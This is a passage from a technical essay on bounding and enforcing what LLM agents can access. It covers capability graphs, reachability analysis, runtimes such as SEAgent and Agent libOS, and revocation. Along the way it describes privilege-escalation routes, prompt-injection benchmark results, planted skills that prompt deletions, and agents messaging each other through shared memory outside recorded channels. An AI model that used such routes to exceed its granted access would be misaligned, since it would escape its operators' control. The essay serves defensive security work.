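2. The intake agent takes the g right over the helper from the operations agent.
3. The intake agent grants the helper the right to call ticket-search.
4. The operations agent takes that right from the helper.

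Among subjects, an agent can obtain a right exactly when a chain of t and g edges, pointing in any direction, connects it to a subject that already has the right. If the chain runs through passive nodes such as files, only certain patterns of t and g edges allow this, but the answer still depends only on the starting graph. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* that the test takes time proportional to the size of that graph, even though agents may create any number of new nodes.

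New nodes have little effect here because no rule can create a right to an existing node unless some node already holds that right. A newly created helper starts with no rights to existing nodes and can pass on only the rights that others give it. Bishop says a fast test exists because the rules are mono-operational, but the create rule adds both a node and an edge, so it does not fit the 1976 definition. More likely, a fast test exists because the four rules can only copy existing rights along existing connections, while the commands in the undecidability proof can encode a whole program.

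If every handoff in the example also has a t edge, the intake and operations agents form one group and the archive and cleanup agents form another. No chain of t or g edges connects the groups, so the intake agent can never obtain delete-records, however many helpers the agents create.

Snyder also computes the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to move. The take step needs one subject, and the reverse transfer needs two. A security team can use this number to roughly estimate how many agents an attacker would have to control.

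### New connections from old ones

Object-capability systems make this kind of limit a basic principle. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists the only ways in which one object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another, Carol:

- Bob has the reference from the beginning.
- Bob creates Carol.
- Someone who already has a reference to Carol creates Bob and includes it.
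- Someone who has references to both Bob and Carol sends Bob the one to Carol.

Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two parts of a graph have no connection, no node can introduce them to each other, so they stay separate forever. In the example, no edge in either direction joins the intake agent's eight nodes to the other three, so under these rules the agent could never reach the archive group.

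Once agents can pass access to each other, the forward search no longer gives an upper limit on future access. For example, if the archive agent could hand off to the intake agent, the intake agent's reachable set would still have eight nodes, because the new edge leads towards that agent. But the archive agent could include a reference to delete-records in the handoff, and the intake agent could then use it. To find the upper limit, the analyst has to ignore the direction of edges, as in the take-grant test among subjects.

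Ordinary agent software breaks the principle in several ways. Miller excludes forged references and global variables that any object can change, but agents have close equivalents of both. An agent can read a web address in a ticket, or guess one, and contact a server that nobody introduced it to. Agents that share a memory file or a public website can exchange messages without any recorded connection, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Any program on the machine where run-query runs can also use the attached service account without being introduced to it.

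Tools that accept names as text have a related weakness. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the program receives two names and needs the user's full file access to open whatever they refer to. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens both files first and passes only those two open files to the program. Most agent tools, including run-query, work like cp.

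A company could use long, unguessable addresses instead of ordinary names, since nobody can use such an address without learning it from someone who knows it. This would restore the principle, but new access would follow the data edges instead of the call edges, because a language model can repeat an address anywhere it can send text.

A new skill or a new tool on a server does not necessarily break the principle. The employee who installs the skill or the vendor who adds the tool acts as the introducer, but the graph usually omits them. An administrator who can configure both the operations agent and the archive agent connects the two groups, so they were never fully separate. They stay apart only as long as the administrator, and any software with the administrator's rights, keeps them apart.

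### When nobody knows the rules

Suppose a vendor runs one of the servers and may add any tool at any time. The recorded graph is the same whether the vendor adds a deletion tool tomorrow or never does. Any computation on that graph gives the same answer in both cases, so an answer that the agent will never be able to reach a deletion tool would be wrong if the vendor adds one. More computing power does not help, because the graph does not record what the vendor will do.

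The analyst can treat the server as a catch-all node, like a shell. The company can also use software outside the agents to restrict what the server may add, so the analyst knows the rules.

### Undecidable behaviour and safe upper bounds

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from undecidability. They argue that agents with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so predicting whether one will take a particular action is as hard as predicting whether a program will ever stop. In their view, this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible".

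The proof uses an agent instructed to simulate a Turing machine and to perform a forbidden action, DELETE_ROOT, if and only if the machine stops. A perfect checker of agents would have to determine whether the machine stops, which no algorithm can do for every machine. The argument is sound for an idealized agent that has unlimited memory and follows its instructions exactly.

But it rules out only a checker that always answers "yes" or "no" correctly. An analyst who looks at the agent's access instead of its instructions may find that the agent has no access to anything that can delete the root directory. Then the agent cannot delete it, whether or not the machine stops. If the agent does have that access, the analyst answers "maybe". Miller and Shapiro describe such a conservative bound, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". In Miller's version, the exact set of effects a program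 will eventually have is intractable to compute, but it lies inside a larger set that is easy to compute from the connections alone.

An upper bound on the rights an agent can gain can be computed even for the access matrix, where the exact question is undecidable. The analyst ignores all deletions and uses a single node for all the helpers that descend from the same original agent. If each helper in a real sequence of commands is replaced by its group's node, every right that a command checks for is still present, so every right that appears in reality also appears in the merged graph. Harrison and colleagues merge nodes in a similar way in their proof for mono-operational systems. With start-helper and share-tool, the example needs only four extra nodes, and the computation shows that the intake agent can never reach delete-records.

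Merging more nodes makes the answer less precise. If one node represented all helpers in the deployment, the intake agent would seem to reach delete-records through a helper that the cleanup agent had started. If an analyst merged the new tape cells in the 1976 proof, the order of the symbols would be lost, and the answer would often be "maybe" even for machines that never reach their final state. A bound can be computed even though the exact question is undecidable, because the result is allowed to be "maybe".

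The survey itself relies on such bounds. One part of its risk score measures how far an action's effects could spread, and Shi and colleagues cite methods that count every resource a subject can reach in a permission graph. A company can compute this measure of possible damage before the agent runs, but it doesn't show how likely the damage is.

The best defense of the survey is that a bound can be correct and still too loose to use. In one of its examples, an agent with permission to read email might summarize meeting notes or look for password-reset links, and the reachable set is the same in both cases. A company that wants the summaries has to grant the permission, so it can't use the bound to tell a good use from a bad one.

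In another case, services such as WeChat and Alipay reportedly froze the accounts of people using a phone with a built-in agent in December 2025. Users had asked the agent to buy tickets in flash sales, and it tapped the screen so much faster than a person could that the services took it for a bot. The agent had permission to tap the screen and was doing what its users wanted. The harm came from the speed of the taps, which a reachability graph does not record.

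These cases show that a bound cannot replace checks made while an agent runs. A bound can still be useful, but how much it excludes varies between deployments. With the sharing rule alone, the intake agent's bound excludes three of the eleven nodes, including the deletion tool, but with the mailbox rule it excludes nothing. The bound for an agent with a shell and open internet access will usually exclude nothing either.

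An analyst can tighten a bound by considering how trusted components behave. If run-query accepted only a customer number and always ran the same query, the analyst could leave out its edge to payroll, even though the account still had access. Miller recommends this kind of bound because it is smaller than one based on connections alone and still safe, but it depends on the component behaving as the analyst believes.

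### Access that ends or runs out

All these upper bounds let the graph grow but never shrink, so they overstate access when permissions end. Miller describes a common way to make access revocable, called Redell's caretaker. Alice gives Bob a reference to a small program that forwards his requests to Carol, instead of a reference to Carol herself, and keeps a switch that turns the program off. Once Alice uses the switch, Bob can no longer affect Carol. But the references from Bob to the forwarder and from the forwarder to Carol remain, so a search that looks only at references still finds a path. Miller says that analyses of this kind led some researchers to conclude that capability systems could not support revocation.

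A growing graph can also combine permissions that never existed together. Suppose the operations agent is allowed to query payroll on Monday, but loses that permission before it is allowed to send email on Tuesday. The fixed point contains both edges, so the payroll-leak rule applies. This is a false alarm if the company also erased everything the agent had read or saved. But if the agent kept its notes, the leak is possible, because it may still have copies of the salaries.

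One-time permissions cause a different error. If a manager approves a single $200 refund, the node "paid refund" enters the reachable set and stays there. The set records only whether a refund is possible, not how many the agent can pay. To limit the agent to one refund, the model has to delete the approval once the agent has used it. The access matrix can express this deletion, but exact analysis then has to follow the order of commands, and that problem is PSPACE-complete even when commands can't create new nodes.

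Ignoring deletions is safe only if the analyst also ignores conditions that require something to be absent. Suppose an agent may gain run-query only while it cannot send email. An analysis that never deletes the email edge but still enforces this condition would never add run-query, so it would report payroll as unreachable even though the agent could give up email first. Tan and colleagues avoid this mistake by dropping such conditions when they build the supergraph.

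After a revocation, the analyst can recompute what the agent can reach from the remaining edges. If the agent keeps its memory, the new graph also needs edges from the agent to the data it saved. The old result still describes what could have happened before the change, which helps someone investigating where the salary data went.

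## Enforcing a boundary so that the enumeration stays true

Leaving an edge out of a graph does not block the action it represents. A runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, can block it by refusing every action that nobody has granted. Under this default-deny rule, the closed-world assumption holds for everything the runtime checks, because an edge missing from the list of grants is also missing from the system. A set that contains the agent and has no edges leading out is then an upper limit on what the agent can reach, even if nobody has searched for every connection.

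The rule works only if no action can bypass the check, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that one action by an agent may affect several tools, other agents and outside services. A check on the first call can therefore miss the later effects.

### Recomputing after a change

The simplest way to keep a reachable set correct is to update it whenever an edge changes. When an edge from u to v is added, the set stays the same if u is outside it or v is already in it, and the analyst only stores the edge. Otherwise the worklist algorithm adds v and continues from there. For example, when the intake agent gains a handoff to the archive agent, the algorithm follows three more edges after the new one and adds three nodes. The total work for any number of added edges is about the same as for one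 search of the final graph, because each node still enters the worklist at most once.

Removing the same handoff is harder. Keeping every node that another node in the set leads to would wrongly leave the archive and cleanup agents in the set, along with delete-records, because the two agents lead to each other. Reference counting has the same problem with cycles.

The algorithm can use the recorded predecessors to update the set correctly after an edge into v is removed. If that edge is not the one recorded for v, every node in the set still has its recorded path, and the set doesn't change. If it is the recorded edge, the algorithm takes out v and every node whose recorded path runs through v, then restores any that can still be reached from the remaining nodes. In the example, it takes out three nodes and restores none. In the worst case this means searching the whole graph again, but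 that search is fast enough that a company can start over after each edge is removed.

Detecting a change usually takes much longer than recomputing the reachable set. If a server adds a deletion tool at 9:00 and the company scans its servers at 10:00, the computed set is wrong for an hour. A runtime can prevent this by keeping each new tool, handoff or helper switched off until the analysis includes it. That doesn't help if an existing tool changes, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service.

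The result of a check can also become outdated before the agent acts. Suppose a manager approves one refund, and two agents each check that it is still available before either has paid it. Both checks succeed, and the company pays twice. To prevent this, the system must check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step. For files and other resources, the survey describes ZTAC, a system that works out which object a name refers to and then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object.

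### A graph built from the calls themselves

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe SEAgent, which avoids an outdated graph by building a new one during each round, from a user's request to the final answer. The graph starts with only the user, the first agent and an edge between them. Each tool call adds a node and an edge to it from the agent, and the tool's result adds an edge back. Messages between agents and retrieved documents also add edges.

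Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of rules. Each rule describes a path and the labels of the nodes on it. One rule blocks a path from any tool that returns sensitive personal data to the email tool. In the example deployment, it would stop this sequence at the last step:

run-query → operations agent → send-email

This graph records how data could have flowed in one round. It includes connections that nobody knew about beforehand, as long as the calls pass through SEAgent, but it can't show what an agent will be able to reach next.

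On the AgentDojo benchmark, 39% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. With SEAgent, none succeeded there or on the InjecAgent benchmark. The model was still easy to fool. In InjecAgent's tests of stealing financial data, the undefended agent obeyed the attacker in 46% of cases, and SEAgent's rules were triggered in 50%. In 214 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, the rules caused two false alarms, both when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. In a separate test with several agents, checking the rules took three to six milliseconds on average.

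The perfect scores depend on correct labels. A language model labelled the benchmark tools, and people corrected the results. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy, and they tested the confused-deputy defence only in a case study. The labels are also fixed. Because run-query can read payroll, it needs the "personal data" label, so the rule would block email after every query, even one that returned only a ticket number.

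SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. A new kind of attack succeeds unless someone has already written a rule that covers its path, and a user who clicks "always allow this pattern" adds a permanent exception. At the end of each round, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts. A memory module then restores the entries that the next request needs, with their connections. But text that an agent saved in an ordinary file would come back with the file reader's label, whatever its original source.

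### A ceiling that new tools cannot raise

An authority ceiling is a limit on what an agent may affect that the agent's own actions cannot raise. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds a runtime around this idea. Let A be the set of actions that the model can request, C the agent's rights over existing resources, and M the ceiling for its task. New skills, tools, helpers and servers can all enlarge A, but the design requires that

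A grows ⇏ C grows, and A grows ⇏ M grows

where ⇏ means "does not imply". Being able to see a tool gives the agent no right to use it.

When an agent requests an operation, Agent libOS allows it only if six conditions all hold:

- The agent is still running.
- It holds a capability, here a record that names the resource and the permitted operations.
- The operation is within the task's ceiling.
- A fixed rule or a person approves it.
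- The agent has enough of its budget left, for example for model calls or data transfers.
- The request goes through one of the runtime's own operations, such as reading a file, which identifies the actual resource and checks the rights to it.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. A person's approval doesn't help if the agent lacks the capability, and a narrow ceiling still limits a broad capability.

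Suppose the operations agent loads a skill that tells it to clean up old records with delete-records. The model can now see the tool and request a deletion. The runtime identifies the records, finds that the agent has no capability to delete them, and refuses. Starting a helper doesn't get around this, because attenuation limits the helper to rights the agent already has. Restoring a copy of the agent saved before an administrator withdrew a right doesn't bring that right back, since the runtime checks the saved rights against the current ones.

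A reachability analysis can then list the agent's capabilities, limited by the ceiling, instead of its tools. The list stays valid however many tools the agent acquires, until someone grants it more capabilities. The ceiling covers only resources that already existed, because an agent may also receive rights over things it creates, such as a new data object or a private workspace. The operator has to write the ceiling explicitly. Otherwise the runtime records only the agent's initial rights, and later grants can exceed them.

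Agent libOS checks rights twice to catch changes between the first check and the action. It first records the intended action and reserves any one-time permission. Just before acting, it checks the rights again and confirms that the destination and the server's registered description have not changed. If the program crashes after sending a request, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request, because the first one may have succeeded.

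Data leaving the system must pass a separate check. The runtime labels data by sensitivity and source, and the operator decides which recipients may receive data with each label, so permission to send email is not enough to send salaries to a customer. For some sensitive data, a person can approve a single transfer, and the approval covers only that exact content and recipient.

### What the tests of the ceiling show

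Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks, including attempts to gain access through new skills, generated tools, helpers and saved copies. The runtime carried out 119 effects, such as file changes and calls to other programs, and none was unauthorized. It also didn't block any permitted action. A simple wrapper that passed tool calls straight through produced 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorized.

Removing one protection at a time shows which ones prevented unauthorized effects in the tests. Without separate memory areas for each agent, two of 121 effects were unauthorized. When helpers could receive more rights than their parents, one of 120 effects was unauthorized. Removing the approval step produced no unauthorized effects, so these tasks provide no evidence that approvals prevented any.

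Zero out of 119 effects would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5% even if they were a random sample, which they are not, because the tasks follow fixed plans written for the test. These scripted plans are useful for checking that the software enforces its rules in known situations, since a script can request a forbidden action that a real model might avoid. They can't show that the runtime checks every route, and one unchecked route would be enough to break the limit.

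Another 42 runs used a real language model. Twelve were longer tasks, such as repairing code or handling a refund in a browser while ignoring a planted instruction, and all were safe and successful. The other 30 tested whether showing the model fewer tools at the start helps it work. The model was fully correct in 13 of 15 runs in each group. Those 30 runs provide little evidence about security, because the agent's access was the same in both groups. All 42 runs used one model configuration.

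Agent libOS checks whether an agent may call an MCP server, but doesn't confine a server that runs on the same machine and exchanges messages through standard input and output. Such a server is an ordinary program with the rights of the host account. If run-query were one, it could open any file that the host account can open, even when the agent held only the right to look up a customer. A shell or other program that the operator has authorized creates the same gap. The graph therefore needs an edge from each such program to the host account.

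In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of checks that run in the same process as the agent. These checks can inspect the parameters of a tool call but may miss another program that the tool starts. The paper proposes linking each permission to the operating system's checks and monitoring every program the tool starts, directly or indirectly.

### Tools that arrive with a role

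Another approach is to control which tools an agent can discover. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe Skilder, their own company's product. An agent starts with four general tools and a catalogue of roles, such as "Tier 1 Support". When it learns a role, it receives that role's instructions and skills and can call that role's tools. A router outside the model blocks every other call. The operator fixes the catalogue at the start of the session, so the agent cannot learn a role outside it, even if a user persuades it to try.

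Learned roles accumulate, and the agent can learn a second one without asking. A reviewer should therefore count the tools of every role in the catalogue as reachable from the start. Putting a tool that reads payroll and a tool that sends email in separate roles does not prevent a leak if both roles are in the catalogue.

The researchers tested six models in 13 scenarios and saw no forbidden call go through. In one scenario, a user receives ordinary support and then claims that a manager has approved deleting some accounts.

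| Setup | Trials with a destructive call | Trials in which admin tools were reachable |
|---|---|---|
| All tools in one list | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Specialist agents, all available | 3 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Specialist agents, limited to the user's role | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Skilder | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

In the second row, the specialists usually refused, but the tools stayed within reach in every trial, so good behaviour is weak evidence of limited access. The third row shows that the protection comes from the fixed limit, which a company can also apply to a group of ordinary agents.

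In another scenario, a customer demands a $1,200 refund and the role's limit is $500. With Skilder, no refund above the limit went through, but the agents issued nine $500 refunds that the customer had not asked for. A limit caps the damage from a bad decision but does not prevent the decision. Agents attempted a refund above the limit in only one trial, so the score of 60 out of 60 for enforcing it comes mostly from agents that never tried to exceed it.

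Stettler and colleagues used a simulated router and artificial tool responses, so the results test the design. Having to learn roles also made ordinary work less reliable for some models. Across four basic scenarios, agents succeeded in 198 of 240 trials with Skilder and 229 of 240 with a single list. The difference arose mainly because two of the smaller models often failed to learn a role or use its tools correctly.

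### Withdrawing a permission that agents have passed on

Taking access away is harder than limiting it in advance, because agents may already have passed it on. Suppose a support manager authorizes the operations agent to email customers about a delayed delivery. The agent queues 200 messages in the mail service and schedules a helper to send reminders. The manager then cancels the task. The agent confirms the cancellation, its login token stops working, and its program exits. The mail service may still send all 200 messages, because it has already accepted them and does not check the token again.

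Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call the manager's original permission a root. A carrier is anything that can preserve or use the root's authority, such as a queued message, a scheduled job, a reservation or a credential that an agent has passed to a helper. Withdrawing the root leaves these carriers in place unless the services that hold them also act.

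One response is to cancel everything that descends from the withdrawn permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) does this and checks the whole chain of permissions when an action runs, so a worker that resumes after the cancellation cannot proceed. But an agent may work for several people. If the finance team has separately authorized the same helper, cancelling everything that descends from the support manager's permission would stop the finance team's work too. *VERA* (2026) tests a system that removes one delegation at a time. Cancelling the whole subtree would have wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases, and the system preserved the agent in all of them. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which a cancellation limited to one operator's systems misses agents that another organization runs.

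Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps track of which root permissions are enough for each piece of work. If A is the manager's permission and B the finance team's, then:

- {A}, {B} means that either permission is enough. After A ends, the work may continue if it explicitly switches to B.
- {A, B} means that the work needs both, so it must stop when either one ends.

To withdraw A, a central record first makes the "cut", which retires A and prevents anyone from deriving new permissions from it. Each service that can carry out an action then installs a "fence", a local rule that rejects any later action still relying on A. Work that agents have already scheduled can still take effect between the cut and the fence, so the service has to account for each such action. The protocol also tracks messages between services, because the services' reports can all be true and still miss unfinished work. One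 service could report that it had nothing left to send just before an agent gave it a message, and another could report an empty inbox just before that message arrived.

The protocol gives one of three answers. "Quiescent" means that A can no longer cause a new action at any listed service. "Not quiescent" means that the protocol has found work that can still cause one. The answer is "indeterminate" if a service cannot provide enough evidence, and waiting longer doesn't change that to "quiescent".

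The researchers tested an already scheduled action under different conditions on one computer. The action still went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the one run with a cut but no fence. A cut and a fence together stopped it in both runs, as well as after a restart and when another program was using outdated information. All 17 test cases, including these, gave the expected result. They show why the fence is necessary, but the tests used no real mail service, queue or cloud provider. If a provider lacked a suitable fence or records, the answer would be indeterminate.

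An edge should therefore stay in the graph until the service at its far end has confirmed the fence. If an analyst removes it when the manager clicks "cancel", the graph may show that the agent cannot send email while 200 messages are still waiting to be sent.

### Listing access at the account and the network

All these methods are easier to check when the list describes what the account, network and available credentials allow. Tool names change often and are a poor guide to what the tools do, whereas a database or firewall applies its own rules whichever tool sends the request.

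Suppose the intake and operations agents run on one machine with all their tools, and the two unused agents and delete-records are on another. A firewall lets the first machine contact only the ticket store, the database server and the mail server, and nobody on that machine can change the firewall. The service account can read both data stores and write to the customer database. If the machine holds no other useful credentials, anything running on it can at most search tickets, read or change customer records, read payroll and send email.

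| Change | Effect on the tool graph | Effect on the machine's list |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent gains a handoff to the archive agent | Grows from 8 reachable nodes to 11 | None, because the firewall blocks the connection |
| The operations agent starts a local helper with delete-records | Grows from 8 to 10 | None, for the same reason |
| The operations agent gets a shell | Needs an edge to everything the machine can contact | None |
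| An administrator gives the account access to a third table | Grows from 8 to 9 | Adds the table |

The list is less precise than the tool graph. It includes changes to customer records even if run-query only reads them, and it is the same for every program on the machine. Each of the two agents would have its own list if they ran on separate machines under separate accounts. But the list changes only when someone changes a grant, a network rule or a credential, and administrators can require a review of each such change.

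Enforcing a boundary also makes repairs more reliable. Removing the service account's right to read payroll would stop the agent from reading it through run-query or through a shell logged in as that account. But an agent with a shell could still log in to the same database server with an administrator's password from a customer note. If the company moved payroll to a server that the firewall blocks the agent's machine from reaching, the agent could not use the password from that machine.

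If the archive agent accepts tasks by email, the operations agent can still contact it through the mail server, and the firewall will allow the message. The company would have to block the archive agent's address at the mail server or include the archive agent's access in the list.

A reviewer should list the access that credentials actually give, which may be broader than the policy someone approved. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits any email. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver a message to Bob. They state the requirement as a subset relation, here in words:

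effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy permits

The survey compares systems that enforce such limits on tool calls, web requests, programs and individual objects. A tool-call check can inspect the recipient's name but may miss a program that the tool starts. A network check covers that program too, but may detect only an encrypted connection to the mail server. With both checks, the company has a broad limit that is hard to bypass and a narrower one for requests that go through the expected tool.

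### Effects beyond the boundary

The company's checks can't control what an outside recipient does with data. Once the operations agent has emailed a customer's record to a supplier, the supplier can forward it or paste it into another company's agent. Zhang excludes such forwarding from the runtime's guarantees, even for recipients that the operator trusts. If the agent sends its context to an outside language model provider, that provider is also a recipient. An analyst who needs an upper limit on where salary data could end up has to treat every permitted outside recipient as a catch-all node.

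Some services also act on their own authority. If the finance team pays refunds requested by email, the operations agent can cause a payment without access to the payment system. The machine's list shows only "send email", and neither the firewall nor the database receives a forbidden request. The finance team makes the payment with its own permissions, so it has to enforce the limit, for example by requiring approval in a system where the agent has no account.
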